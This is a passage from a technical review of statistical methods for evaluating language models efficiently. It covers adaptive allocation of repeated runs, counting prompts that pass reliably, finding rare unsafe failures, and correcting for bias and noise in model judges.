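| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

If most prompts have all passes or all failures, a prompt with four passes in a row is probably one that the model almost always passes, so it gets few new runs. But four passes could easily be luck if mixed results are common.

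The combined estimate in step 5 is unbiased even if the Beta model is wrong. The pilot average is unbiased because every prompt gets the same number of pilot runs. The average of the new runs is unbiased because the pilot results affect how many new runs a prompt gets, but not whether those runs pass. To keep the combined estimate unbiased, the evaluator has to fix w in advance and keep the two averages separate. Merging all of a prompt's runs into one pass rate would bring back the bias of the naive rule.

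### How much it saves

Shen and colleagues tested six Qwen models on 18 groups of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge problems. They ran each of the 1,418 problems 1,024 times on every model, about 8.7 million responses in all, and treated the pass rates as the true ones. They left out one of the 108 combinations of model and group because the model passed each problem either every time or never. For each of the remaining 107, they simulated 8,192 pilots and calculated the resulting variance.

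The table shows the average variance as a percentage of the variance with equal runs per prompt. The ideal allocation requires knowing every pass rate in advance. The separate priors column is for a version that gives each prompt the same fixed Beta prior and does not learn about the benchmark as a whole.

| Runs per prompt | Ideal allocation | Naive rule | Separate priors | Speculative Evaluation |
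|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.7% | 94.3% | 89.6% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 92.6% | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| 32 | 39.5% | 91.9% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| 64 | 39.3% | 91.5% | 67.0% | 66.4% |

Most of the improvement over the naive rule comes from simply having a prior, which prevents estimates of zero. Learning about the benchmark as a whole lowers the variance by only another 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Speculative Evaluation, because Shen and colleagues tuned both alternatives on the test results. They also adapted Morikawa and colleagues' method, which came within two percentage points of theirs at every budget after similar tuning. But it needs each result before it can choose the next run, so it is hard to do many runs at once.

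The method falls well short of the ideal allocation because it must use some of its runs to estimate the variances. With eight runs per prompt, four go to the pilot, whose average has a weight of 0.48 in the combined estimate. Even if every variance were known exactly after the pilot, the combined estimate would have about 68% of the variance from dividing the runs equally. With 64 runs per prompt, 16 go to the pilot, its weight is 0.22, and the percentage falls to about 51%. The rest of the gap comes from errors in the estimated variances, which are larger when the pilot has fewer runs.

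The confidence interval shrinks by a smaller percentage than the variance. Reducing the variance to 87.2% narrows the interval by about 7%, and reducing it to 66.4% narrows the interval by about 19%. For the AIME problems with 32 runs each, the margin of error falls from 1.85 to 1.70 points.

Speculative Evaluation gave a lower variance than equal runs in nearly every combination. The exception was one model on a set of 100 mathematics problems, where its pass rate was below 0.2 or above 0.8 on all but four problems. In that case, the variance was 2.4% higher than with equal runs at 16 runs per prompt and 0.4% higher at 32, although the ideal allocation would have reduced it by about 23%. The pilot had too few runs to distinguish problems the model almost always passes from those it occasionally fails.

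The gain also applies only to the score on these particular prompts. When Zhou and colleagues used five runs per problem to predict performance on new problems, variation between runs made up only 6.4% of the variance for the median model. Halving the between-run variance would narrow the interval by less than 2%.

### Waiting for the pilot

A pilot can slow an evaluation down without adding runs, because the evaluator can't divide the remaining runs until the slowest pilot run finishes, and some processors stand idle in the meantime. With eight runs per prompt, this wait made the evaluation take 34% longer than dividing the runs equally.

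The "speculative" part of the method fills this gap by starting new runs while the last pilot runs are still going. The computer uses the results so far to predict which runs it will need, and later discards any that the final allocation does not include. To avoid bias, it numbers the runs on each prompt in advance and keeps them in that order. Keeping whichever runs finished first would favour short answers, which may be right more or less often than long ones.

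Shen and colleagues compared the method with running every prompt the same number of times, with enough extra runs to reach about the same precision. The table shows how much longer each approach took than equal runs per prompt at the original budget, excluding the time spent grading answers.

| Runs per prompt | Speculative Evaluation | More equal runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.2% | 3.8% |
| 16 | 2.9% | 13.6% |
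| 32 | 5.5% | 28.0% |
| 64 | 6.6% | 42.8% |

With eight runs per prompt, an evaluator does better to divide the runs equally among prompts and make a few more of them. From 16 runs per prompt upwards, Speculative Evaluation is faster, although its runs take somewhat more computation on average. At 64 runs per prompt, the runs it keeps need 5.6% more computation than the same number of equally divided runs, apparently because prompts with unpredictable results tend to need longer answers. The allocation ignores this difference. Dividing each prompt's share by the square root of its computation per run, as Morikawa and colleagues do for labels, would account for it.

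## Counting the prompts on which a system behaves reliably

Two systems with the same average pass rate of 90% can behave differently. One might pass each prompt nine times out of ten, while the other always passes 90 prompts out of 100 and always fails the other ten. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate summaries that distinguish such systems. Like Ji and colleagues, they treat evaluation as a bandit problem and keep a Beta distribution for each arm, but each arm is a single prompt instead of a group of inputs, and each pull is one run of the system on that prompt.

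### Three summaries of the same pass rates

Kher and colleagues consider the mean pass rate, the number of prompts whose pass rate is above a chosen threshold ν, and the pass rate of the worst prompt. The table shows all three for some invented systems with 100 prompts each.

| Pass rates | Mean | Prompts above 0.95 | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every prompt | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 on half, 0.8 on half | 0.9 | 50 | 0.8 |
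| 1 on 90 prompts, 0 on ten | 0.9 | 90 | 0 |

One run per prompt gives about 90 passes for each of these systems, so only repeated runs can distinguish them. The mean pass rate predicts how many of the next thousand runs will fail. A company that wants to leave some tasks to an agent unsupervised needs the threshold count, which is the number of prompts on which the agent's pass rate meets a set threshold. The pass rate on the worst prompt matters most for safety, because an attacker can choose that prompt and keep trying.

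The threshold count is harder to estimate than the mean. Suppose the threshold is a pass rate of 0.9, and the evaluator runs each prompt ten times and counts those that pass every time. On average, this count misses 40% of prompts with a pass rate of 0.95 and wrongly includes 11% of those with a pass rate of 0.8. Reweighting the results can't remove this error, because with n runs on a prompt, the expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in the pass rate of degree at most n, and no polynomial jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

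Kher and colleagues instead add up each prompt's probability of being above the threshold, according to its Beta distribution. The result therefore depends on the prior, especially when there are few runs. The estimate for the worst prompt is even more sensitive to the prior. If a system passes all 20 runs on each of 100 prompts, uniform priors still imply a 50% chance that the lowest pass rate is below 79%. This happens because the model treats the prompts as independent, so perfect records on 99 prompts don't raise the estimate for the hundredth. Shen and colleagues' hierarchical model would share information between prompts.

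### What one more run is worth

The evaluator chooses runs to reduce the variance of the threshold count. Let γ be the current probability that a prompt's pass rate is at or below the threshold. The prompt then adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance, and a new run changes only that prompt's term. If p is the predicted chance of a pass, γ₁ the new probability after a pass and γ₀ the new probability after a failure, the expected fall in variance is

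γ(1 − γ) − p γ₁(1 − γ₁) − (1 − p) γ₀(1 − γ₀).

This is the reward for running the prompt. Kher and colleagues test two versions. Thompson sampling draws p at random from the prompt's Beta distribution, while the *greedy* version uses the distribution's mean. In the greedy version, γ₁ and γ₀ average out to γ, so the reward simplifies to

p(1 − p)(γ₀ − γ₁)².

A run is most useful when its result is uncertain and would change the evaluator's view of whether the prompt is above the threshold. The table compares three prompts after ten runs each, with a threshold of 0.9 and uniform priors.

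| Passes in ten runs | Chance of being above 0.9 | After another pass | After a failure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 34% | 11% | 0.0074 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.00000006 |
| 10 | 69% | 72% | 34% | 0.0108 |

The prompt with nine passes is near the threshold, and its reward is about 120,000 times that of the prompt with five. If the goal were to estimate the mean pass rate, the prompt with five passes should get the most runs, because its results vary most. The prompt with ten passes has the highest reward, because ten passes are weak evidence for a pass rate above 0.9 and a single failure would make such a rate much less likely.

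This reward is always positive, so the greedy rule never permanently abandons a prompt. In *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014) studied a similar problem, in which several workers label each item and the majority decides. They proved that if a greedy rule's reward is the expected gain in correct decisions, it can keep labelling one item even with an unlimited budget, because that gain is zero whenever the next label can't change the majority. In *Sequential design of computer experiments*, Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010) chose simulations to reduce the uncertainty about how often an engineered system exceeds a limit.

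In practice, the greedy rule can still neglect a prompt for a long time. With a uniform prior, a prompt that fails its first run has a reward of 0.00016. A prompt exactly at the threshold has a reward of about 1/(2πn) after n runs, so its reward takes about 1,000 runs to fall that low. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.95 fails its first run one time in twenty, and the evaluator may then leave it out of the count. Running every prompt a few times before applying the rule would make this less likely.

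Prompts with pass rates close to the threshold need many runs under any rule. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) shows that the number of runs a prompt needs grows as one over the squared distance between its pass rate and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.89 takes 1,600 times as many runs to classify as one with a pass rate of 0.5. The paper therefore lets the evaluator ignore mistakes on prompts within a margin of the threshold, and adds this margin to each distance. A margin of 0.05 reduces the ratio to 56. The paper's method aims to classify every prompt correctly, whereas *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) minimises the expected number of mistakes, which is closer to what a threshold count requires.

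### Savings on four benchmarks

Kher and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks:

- MT-Bench has 80 open-ended prompts. A run passes if a judge prefers GPT-4o-mini's answer to GPT-4.1-nano's.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests. A run passes if GPT-4o-mini refuses.
- ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text simulation. GPT-5.4-mini attempted 15 of them.
- GAIA asks factual questions that require web searches. GPT-5.4-nano attempted 27 of them.

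The experiments replayed pre-recorded runs 1,000 times to compare two adaptive rules, greedy selection and Thompson sampling, with giving every prompt the same number of runs. Greedy selection needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than equal allocation on the two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. It was slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling. Neither rule saved any runs on JailbreakBench.

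They then repeated the tests at other thresholds. The next table shows how much sooner the greedy rule reached the error that equal allocation had at the end of its budget. That budget was 15 runs per prompt on GAIA and ALFWorld and 50 on the others. "Never" means that the greedy rule did not reach that error and stay there. The last column gives the number of passes, with no failures, that make a prompt 95% likely to be above the threshold, starting from the experiments' Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

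| Threshold | GAIA | ALFWorld | MT-Bench | JailbreakBench | Straight passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 84% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 53% | 53% | never | 72% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 47% | 27% | 52% | 70% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 60% | 54% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 47% | never | never | 18 |
| 0.95 | 67% | 40% | 74% | 0% | 38 |

The main tests used a threshold of 0.95 for JailbreakBench, 0.9 for the agent benchmarks and 0.75 for MT-Bench. The saving on MT-Bench by this measure was 48%.

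The last column helps explain the result on JailbreakBench. GPT-4o-mini refused about 95 of the 100 requests more than 95% of the time. At a threshold of 0.95, each of these prompts needs about 38 of the 50 runs it would get under equal allocation, which leaves few to move to other prompts. At 0.8, nine refusals in a row are enough, and the evaluator can use the rest on the few prompts whose refusal rate is still uncertain. The high threshold also slows the greedy rule's first pass through the benchmark, because after a refusal the rule tends to pick the same prompt again. After 100 runs it had tried 26% of the JailbreakBench prompts, whereas after 27 runs on GAIA it had tried 67%.

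The savings on the agent benchmarks are less certain than they look, because Kher and colleagues did not know the true counts. They measured errors against the same Beta model's estimate from all the recorded runs, and GAIA and ALFWorld had only 20 runs per prompt. With an average of ten runs per prompt, equal allocation's error was 3.4 times the greedy rule's on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When they instead measured errors against the number of prompts that passed more than 90% of their recorded runs, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02.

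Neither reference is the true count, and on GAIA they differ by 1.42 prompts when the count is only about six. The greedy rule therefore arrives sooner at the answer that 20 runs per prompt would give, but that answer is rough. The limit of 20 runs also prevented the rule from using hundreds of runs on one borderline prompt, as it might in a live evaluation. The evidence from MT-Bench is stronger because each prompt had 100 runs and the ratio was about 1.4 by both measures.

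The same reward is also useful for deciding which of two systems behaves reliably on more prompts. Kher and colleagues add the two systems' rewards for each prompt and run both systems on the prompt with the highest total, so both get the same number of attempts at each prompt. They simulated 50 prompts. On ten of them, one system had a pass rate of 0.99 and the other 0.6. With 25 runs per system, this joint rule picked the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation. Choosing prompts separately for each system was more accurate, at 92%.

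### Seventeen passes and six reliable prompts

The agent passed 17 of 27 GAIA questions when run once on each. After repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was six. Kher and colleagues present this as evidence that a single run overstates reliability. They calculate a probability below one in 100 million that as many as 17 questions have a pass rate above 0.9.

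But the number of passes in one run and the number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 are different quantities. A question with a pass rate of 0.6 usually adds to the first and never to the second. A system with a pass rate of exactly 0.9 on every question would pass about 24 of 27 in a single run and have none above 0.9, even though the run overstated nothing. The MT-Bench comparison has the same flaw, because it sets the 41 of 80 prompts that GPT-4o-mini won in one run against the 23 on which its win rate was above 0.75.

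The fair comparison on GAIA is between the single run's 63% and the mean pass rate of 54%, or 17 passes against an expected 14.6. The number of passes in an ordinary run has a standard deviation of at most 2.6, so 17 would not be surprising. Kher and colleagues note that 63% lies outside the 95% interval for the mean, but this interval describes uncertainty about the long-run average and leaves out the variation of a single run. The single run also used a temperature of 0, while the repeated runs used a temperature of 1. As in Miller's example, changing the temperature can change the average, so we can't tell from the nine-point gap how misleading one run at the normal setting would be.

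The repeated runs do show differences between the models that are not visible in the mean. On MT-Bench, each model won about half the time, but GPT-4o-mini won reliably on 23 prompts and GPT-4.1-nano on about 20 others. Because ties counted as wins for GPT-4.1-nano, its 20 or so may include prompts on which the judge mostly saw no difference.

The worst-prompt estimates gave a 90% probability that GPT-4o-mini refused at least one harmful JailbreakBench request less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request would succeed on almost every attempt. In ALFWorld, the agent failed four tasks in its single run, but it completed two of them in at least 10 of 15 repeated runs. With 90% probability, even the hardest task had a pass rate of at least 3%. At that rate, an agent would need about 33 attempts on average to succeed, which may be acceptable if the environment reports success and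 failed attempts do no harm.

### When the model of the scores is wrong

Kher and colleagues also applied the method to graded scores. Two language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, acted as judges and rated the helpfulness of 100 answers from 1 to 5. The researchers wanted to count the answers that a judge would rate 5 more than 75% of the time. They simulated the ratings from each judge's probabilities for the five scores, so they knew the true counts, which were 10 for Qwen and 19 for Gemma.

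One version uses a Dirichlet distribution, which can represent any pattern of scores. For this count, it reduces to the pass-or-fail method, with a rating of 5 as a pass. Adaptive selection matched equal allocation's final accuracy with 81% to 88% fewer ratings. With an average of 20 ratings per answer, its 90% intervals contained the true count in 98% to 100% of simulations, compared with 78% for equal allocation on Qwen. Because the true count was known, these simulations are better evidence of a saving than the agent benchmarks. But Kher and colleagues chose this count because few answers were close to the threshold, which makes the task easier.

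The other version, an *ordinal probit* model, assumes that each answer has a single hidden quality. Each rating adds normally distributed noise to that quality, and fixed cut-offs turn the result into a score. The model learns more from each rating this way, because a 5 also raises its estimate of the chance of a 4. But it cannot represent an answer that the judge rates either 1 or 5 and rarely anything between, as Gemma sometimes did. It treats such ratings as noise around a middling quality, so its estimate of the chance of a 5 can be far off.

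Adaptive selection made this worse. The rule concentrated on the answers with mixed ratings, which the model described wrongly, so the model's intervals narrowed around the wrong count sooner. Its 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of simulations. With Wu and colleagues' Factorized Active Querying, a poor model widens the interval but leaves the estimate unbiased. A threshold count has no comparable correction for a poor model, so an evaluator should check the assumed pattern of scores against some evenly allocated runs.

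### Finding rare failures and estimating their frequency

Very high thresholds are impractical to test. With the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a prompt must pass about 1,900 times in a row before its pass rate is 95% likely to exceed 99.9%. When failures are this rare, evaluators usually want either to find the prompts that can fail or to estimate how often failures happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers machines under software control, treats these as separate tasks with different algorithms.

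The two goals can require opposite allocations. Suppose one prompt fails 40% of the time and has already failed twice, while another fails 1% of the time and has not failed yet. To estimate the average failure rate, Neyman allocation gives the first prompt about five times as many runs as the second. An evaluator who only wants to find prompts that can fail should give all the remaining runs to the second, because the first is already known to fail.

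Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* how much the two quantities can differ. They ran 5,694 safety prompts from AIRBench on two small models, five times each and then, in a separate test, 150 times each.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 runs | Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 runs | Gemma 3n E4B, 5 runs | Gemma 3n E4B, 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
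| Prompts with an unsafe response | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the failure rate, but they missed half or more of the prompts that failed in the longer test. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs and a 22% chance of passing all 150.

To find these prompts with fewer runs, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the text of the prompts and the results of the first five runs, then used it to rank the prompts that had not failed yet. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed later, 2.54 times as many as a random tenth would. For Gemma the factor was 1.87. Prompts similar in meaning to ones that had already failed were more likely to fail, and this accounted for much of the improvement. Ranking Qwen's prompts by that similarity alone gave a factor of 2.40.

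The judge's mistakes matter more for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, the estimated failure rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, but 14% of perfectly safe prompts will be wrongly flagged at least once in 150 runs. In a check of 200 responses, the AIRBench judge agreed with a human on 80%, so some of the newly found prompts may not really fail.

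Discovery can also mean collecting as many serious failures as possible. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded runs of an airline booking agent on 70 scenarios. They weighted each failure from 1 to 5 by its consequences and used Thompson sampling to choose scenarios likely to produce a high total. With 50 runs, their method collected 86% of the highest possible total, compared with 25% for equal allocation. But a scenario adds to the total every time it fails, so the method can reach a high total by repeating scenarios already known to fail, without finding many different problems.

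Direct sampling often gives only an upper limit on a rare failure rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 30 of 49 test cases had no failures in 1,024 runs each. For each of those cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, and the true rate could be far lower.

Importance sampling can help here too, by making failures more common instead of choosing different prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activity so that it fails more often, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The results matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which a black-box evaluator lacks.

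Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead predict a lower bound on how many runs a new prompt will take to produce its first unsafe output. The bound holds for a chosen share of future prompts, such as 90%, less an allowance for the limited calibration data. This guarantee is valid even if successive outputs depend on each other, but it requires the evaluator to set each prompt's run limit before seeing any of its outputs. The limit can vary with the prompt's text. Kher and colleagues' rule would break this requirement because it uses earlier results to choose each run.

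## When the grader is itself a model

Unlike a multiple-choice answer or a program, a summary or a piece of advice can't be checked against an answer key or tests. A person or a model can grade it instead. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts the cost at about $5 per judgment for a person and $0.01 or less for a model. A judge model's scores can be biased and can vary from call to call. Averaging over more calls reduces the variation but not the bias.

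### How bias limits the estimate

Suppose a judge in the 80/20 example passes every correct output, every wrong output on easy inputs, and a fifth of the wrong outputs on hard inputs. Its pass rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, while the true accuracy is 0.892. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

| Outputs scored | Judge: random error | Judge: total error | Human graders: total error |
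|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

However many outputs the judge scores, its total error never falls below 2.8 points, the same error that 123 human grades would give. With 10,000 judge scores, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 91.5% to 92.5% and almost never contains the true accuracy.

An evaluator who knows how often the judge passes right and wrong outputs can correct the bias. Here the judge passes 92% of outputs overall, including all the right ones and 26% of the wrong ones, so the accuracy is (0.92 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) = 0.892. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into the estimate. But measuring the rates requires human grades, and the rates can differ from one system to the next.

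Real judges can differ by far more than 2.8 points in a hundred. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and one another's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench on a scale of 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 8.02 when Qwen was the judge and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. For these answers, picking one of the five judges at random adds a variance of 0.95 to the average score, and all other sources of variation add about 3.3 divided by the number of questions. The standard error is therefore 0.99 points with 80 questions and would still be 0.97 with 8,000.

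### Paying for a better rating on some outputs

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, have a cheap rater score every output and an expensive one score a chosen few. Let G be the cheap rating, H the expensive one, and π(x) the probability that the evaluator buys H for output x. Each output contributes

G + (H − G)/π(x) if the evaluator buys H, and G otherwise.

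The estimate is the average contribution. This is the control variate from active inference, with the cheap rating as the prediction, so the estimate is unbiased for the average expensive rating however poor the cheap rater is. Given both ratings, each contribution has variance (H − G)²(1/π − 1). Write V for the variance of H between outputs and u(x) for the expected squared disagreement on output x. With T outputs, the variance and cost of the estimate are

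variance = [V + average of u(x)(1/π(x) − 1)]/T,

cost = T × [c_g + c_h × average of π(x)],

where c_g and c_h are the prices of the two ratings. Multiplying the two lines cancels T, so the best π is the one that makes the product smallest. If π has to be the same for every output, and D is the average of u(x), the part of the product that depends on π is

c_h π(V − D) + c_g D/π.

This is smallest at

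π = √[(c_g/c_h) × D/(V − D)].

If π can vary, the same argument gives

π(x) = √[(c_g/c_h) × u(x)/(V − D)].

Quadrupling the expected disagreement on an output therefore doubles the chance that the evaluator collects a better rating. If the formula gives a value above 1, the evaluator always collects H and recalculates the other rates.

In the example, the judge is wrong on 1% of easy outputs and 10% of hard ones. If a human rating costs $5 and a judge rating costs $0.01, the evaluator should send 1.7% of the easy outputs and 5.4% of the hard ones to human graders. The table shows the cost of matching the precision of 100 human grades.

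| Method | Outputs | Human grades | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 100 | $500 |
| Judge, with a fixed share checked | 1,086 | 31 | $166 |
| Judge, with checks by expected disagreement | 940 | 23 | $125 |

Most of the saving comes from having the judge. Without it, Neyman allocation between the easy and hard groups would cost about $167.

The method also needs nine times as many outputs, and the prices so far don't include the cost of generating them. If each output from the target system costs $1, the last row costs $1,065, compared with $600 for grading by people only. The evaluator should include that dollar in c_g. The best plan then sends a quarter of the outputs to people and costs about $353.

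### When the gain is small

With a fixed share checked, the cost relative to using people only is

[√(D/V) + √((c_g/c_h)(1 − D/V))]².

Even a free judge cannot bring this below D/V. If D is half of V, a judge's rating has to cost less than 17% as much as a human grade to save any money. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more lenient cut-off, but it assumes that the evaluator pays for the judge's rating even when buying a human grade every time.

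Accurate systems are the hardest case. If a system is right 95% of the time, V is 0.0475. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of the system's outputs, D is 0.05, so the judge's raw verdicts add more noise than they remove. Angelopoulos and colleagues reduce this problem by converting the judge's ratings into calibrated probabilities and, after sampling, choosing how much weight to give them.

Varying the rate between outputs helps only if the disagreement also varies and the evaluator can predict where it is high. The task in the main experiment was to estimate how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The expensive rating was the majority preference from ten calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small Gemma model. For a typical error of 5 points, the active rule needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive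 rater alone would need. On a subset that kept only the comparisons where Gemma was most or least certain, it needed about 50%, but its advantage over a fixed rate was larger, as the theory predicts.

Getting the error down to 5 points takes at most 100 expensive ratings, so the saving was at most 60 ratings. Gemma had first learned to predict Gemini's preferences from other comparisons in a collection of 57,000, and those comparisons were also used to choose the rule's settings. The gain was smaller when the evaluator had to buy 200 expensive ratings to choose them.

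On a question-answering task with human grades, the active rule was only slightly better than a fixed rate. A version given the true disagreements often did much better, so the active rule's weakness was in predicting where the cheap rater would be wrong.

In all these tests, the evaluator chose which outputs to re-rate but not which inputs to run. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best choice of inputs, which is to draw each one with probability proportional to its frequency times the square root of

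the expected value of H² + (1/π − 1)(H − G)².

They leave testing this to future work. Because of the H² term, the best choice depends on whether H counts successes or failures, as with the importance weights in the first section.

### Several judges, or one that may be useless

Evaluators can often choose between a small judge and a larger, more expensive one. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) calculate how many ratings to buy from each rater or combination of raters, based on their prices and how closely their scores agree. The plan uses mostly cheap judges when the budget is small and adds better ones as the budget grows. The method treats all inputs alike, whereas *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also chooses which inputs get the trusted label.

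An evaluator may not know beforehand whether a judge is worth using. R-AutoEval+, a method from Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, works this out as the human labels come in. It tests whether a system's average loss is below a target by betting, as in a confidence sequence. Each bet uses

L + ρ(J̄ − J),

where L is the loss according to a human label, J the loss according to the judge on the same input, and J̄ the judge's average loss on a batch of unlabelled inputs. The weight ρ lies between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1. The method runs bets with several values of ρ side by side and shifts weight to those that have won the most.

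In an example with a true loss of 0.10 and a target of 0.12, the method settled on a ρ of about 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time. It settled on 0.5 for a judge that was right 90% of the time and on 0 for one that was right 70% of the time.

Park and colleagues prove that the method needs no more human labels than the better of ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, but only in the limit as the accepted risk of wrongly passing a system approaches zero. In their experiments, they accepted a 10% risk and used ten values of ρ. At that risk, the combined wealth has to reach 10, but it can be as low as a tenth of the best bet's wealth. In the worst case, the best bet's wealth therefore has to reach 100, which takes about twice as many labels as reaching 10.

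Park and colleagues used the method to find the smallest compressed version of a Llama model that lost at most 10% in performance. With an accurate judge and 100 to 300 human-labelled questions, it found smaller acceptable versions than human labels alone did. With a poor judge, it did as well as human labels alone. They suggest combining the method with active selection but did not do so.

### Dividing repeated calls among outputs

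Saha and colleagues use only the judge and try to reduce the noise in its scores. They call the judge repeatedly on each of K outputs and average the scores. They want the largest error among the K averages to be small, so that no output gets a badly wrong score.

If the evaluator knows the variance σᵢ² of the judge's scores on each output, the next call goes to the output with the highest σᵢ²/nᵢ, where nᵢ is its number of calls so far. This makes nᵢ proportional to σᵢ², whereas Neyman allocation uses σᵢ. With B calls, and noise that has no heavy tails, the largest error is at most

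√[2(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/B × ln(2K/δ)]

with probability at least 1 − δ. With equal calls per output, the sum in this bound becomes K times the largest variance. If a tenth of the outputs have a variance of 1 and the rest 0.1, the adaptive rule needs only 19% as many calls for the same bound.

Benchmarks usually report the average score over all outputs. Setting nᵢ proportional to σᵢ² gives that average exactly the same variance as making the same number of calls for each output. Neyman allocation would reduce the variance by 22% in this example.

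When the variances are unknown, the method, called ROBIN-HOOD, starts with the same number of calls on every output. It then applies the rule to the estimated variances, each raised by a margin that shrinks as calls accumulate. Saha and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for normally distributed noise.

They tested it on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. Two small models rated every answer 30 times on each quality, and the simulations drew from these ratings. The table shows the largest error, in rating points, averaged over the eight combinations of model and quality.

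| Judge calls | Equal calls | ROBIN-HOOD | Variances known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

With 50,000 calls, ROBIN-HOOD was almost as accurate as equal allocation with 100,000. The result depends on the first phase, which used about 20 calls per answer. In a test with about 11 calls per answer, the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls. The theorem would require about 385 calls per answer with these settings, so it does not cover the experiments.

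The method assumes that the judge's errors on each output average out to zero over repeated calls. If the judge consistently rates long answers a point too high, the method converges on the inflated score. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several judges. On HelpSteer2, the errors in its estimates seemed to level off above zero, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus scores used as the truth.

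For each output, Lee and colleagues send all the calls to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. This is the best choice if every judge is unbiased. But a judge that gives every answer a 4 has no variance, so it would get all the calls even if a noisier judge were right on average.

### The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt

Calling one judge repeatedly with one prompt also doesn't show how scores vary between judges and between wordings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing had three judges score 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, using several wordings of the judge's prompt. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 29% came from differences between judges that depended on the response or the wording. Wording by itself contributed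 less than 0.5%. These shares are rough because there were only three judges, but the judges' combined share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

Ordinary standard errors, which omit this variation, were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political applications. The problem gets worse with more data. On Chatbot Arena, 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

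Lowering the temperature can hide the effect of wording. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model compare pairs of answers under 48 wordings. Two calls with the same prompt disagreed 35% of the time at temperature 1 and less than 1% of the time at temperature 0. Yet the variation between wordings was almost five times as large at temperature 0, rising from 0.011 to 0.054 on their scale. The usual estimate didn't show this increase (it was 0.055 at both temperatures) because, with only four calls per prompt, it counted random differences between calls as effects of the wording. A rule that allocates calls by their variance would give the judge hardly any repeats at temperature 0.

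Using several judges does not have to take more calls than using one. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each scores an equal share of the outputs and differences in the judges' leniency cancel. With five calls per MT-Bench question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single judge, compared with 20% with rotation. Any bias that all five judges share remains in the panel's average.

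### What an active estimate then describes

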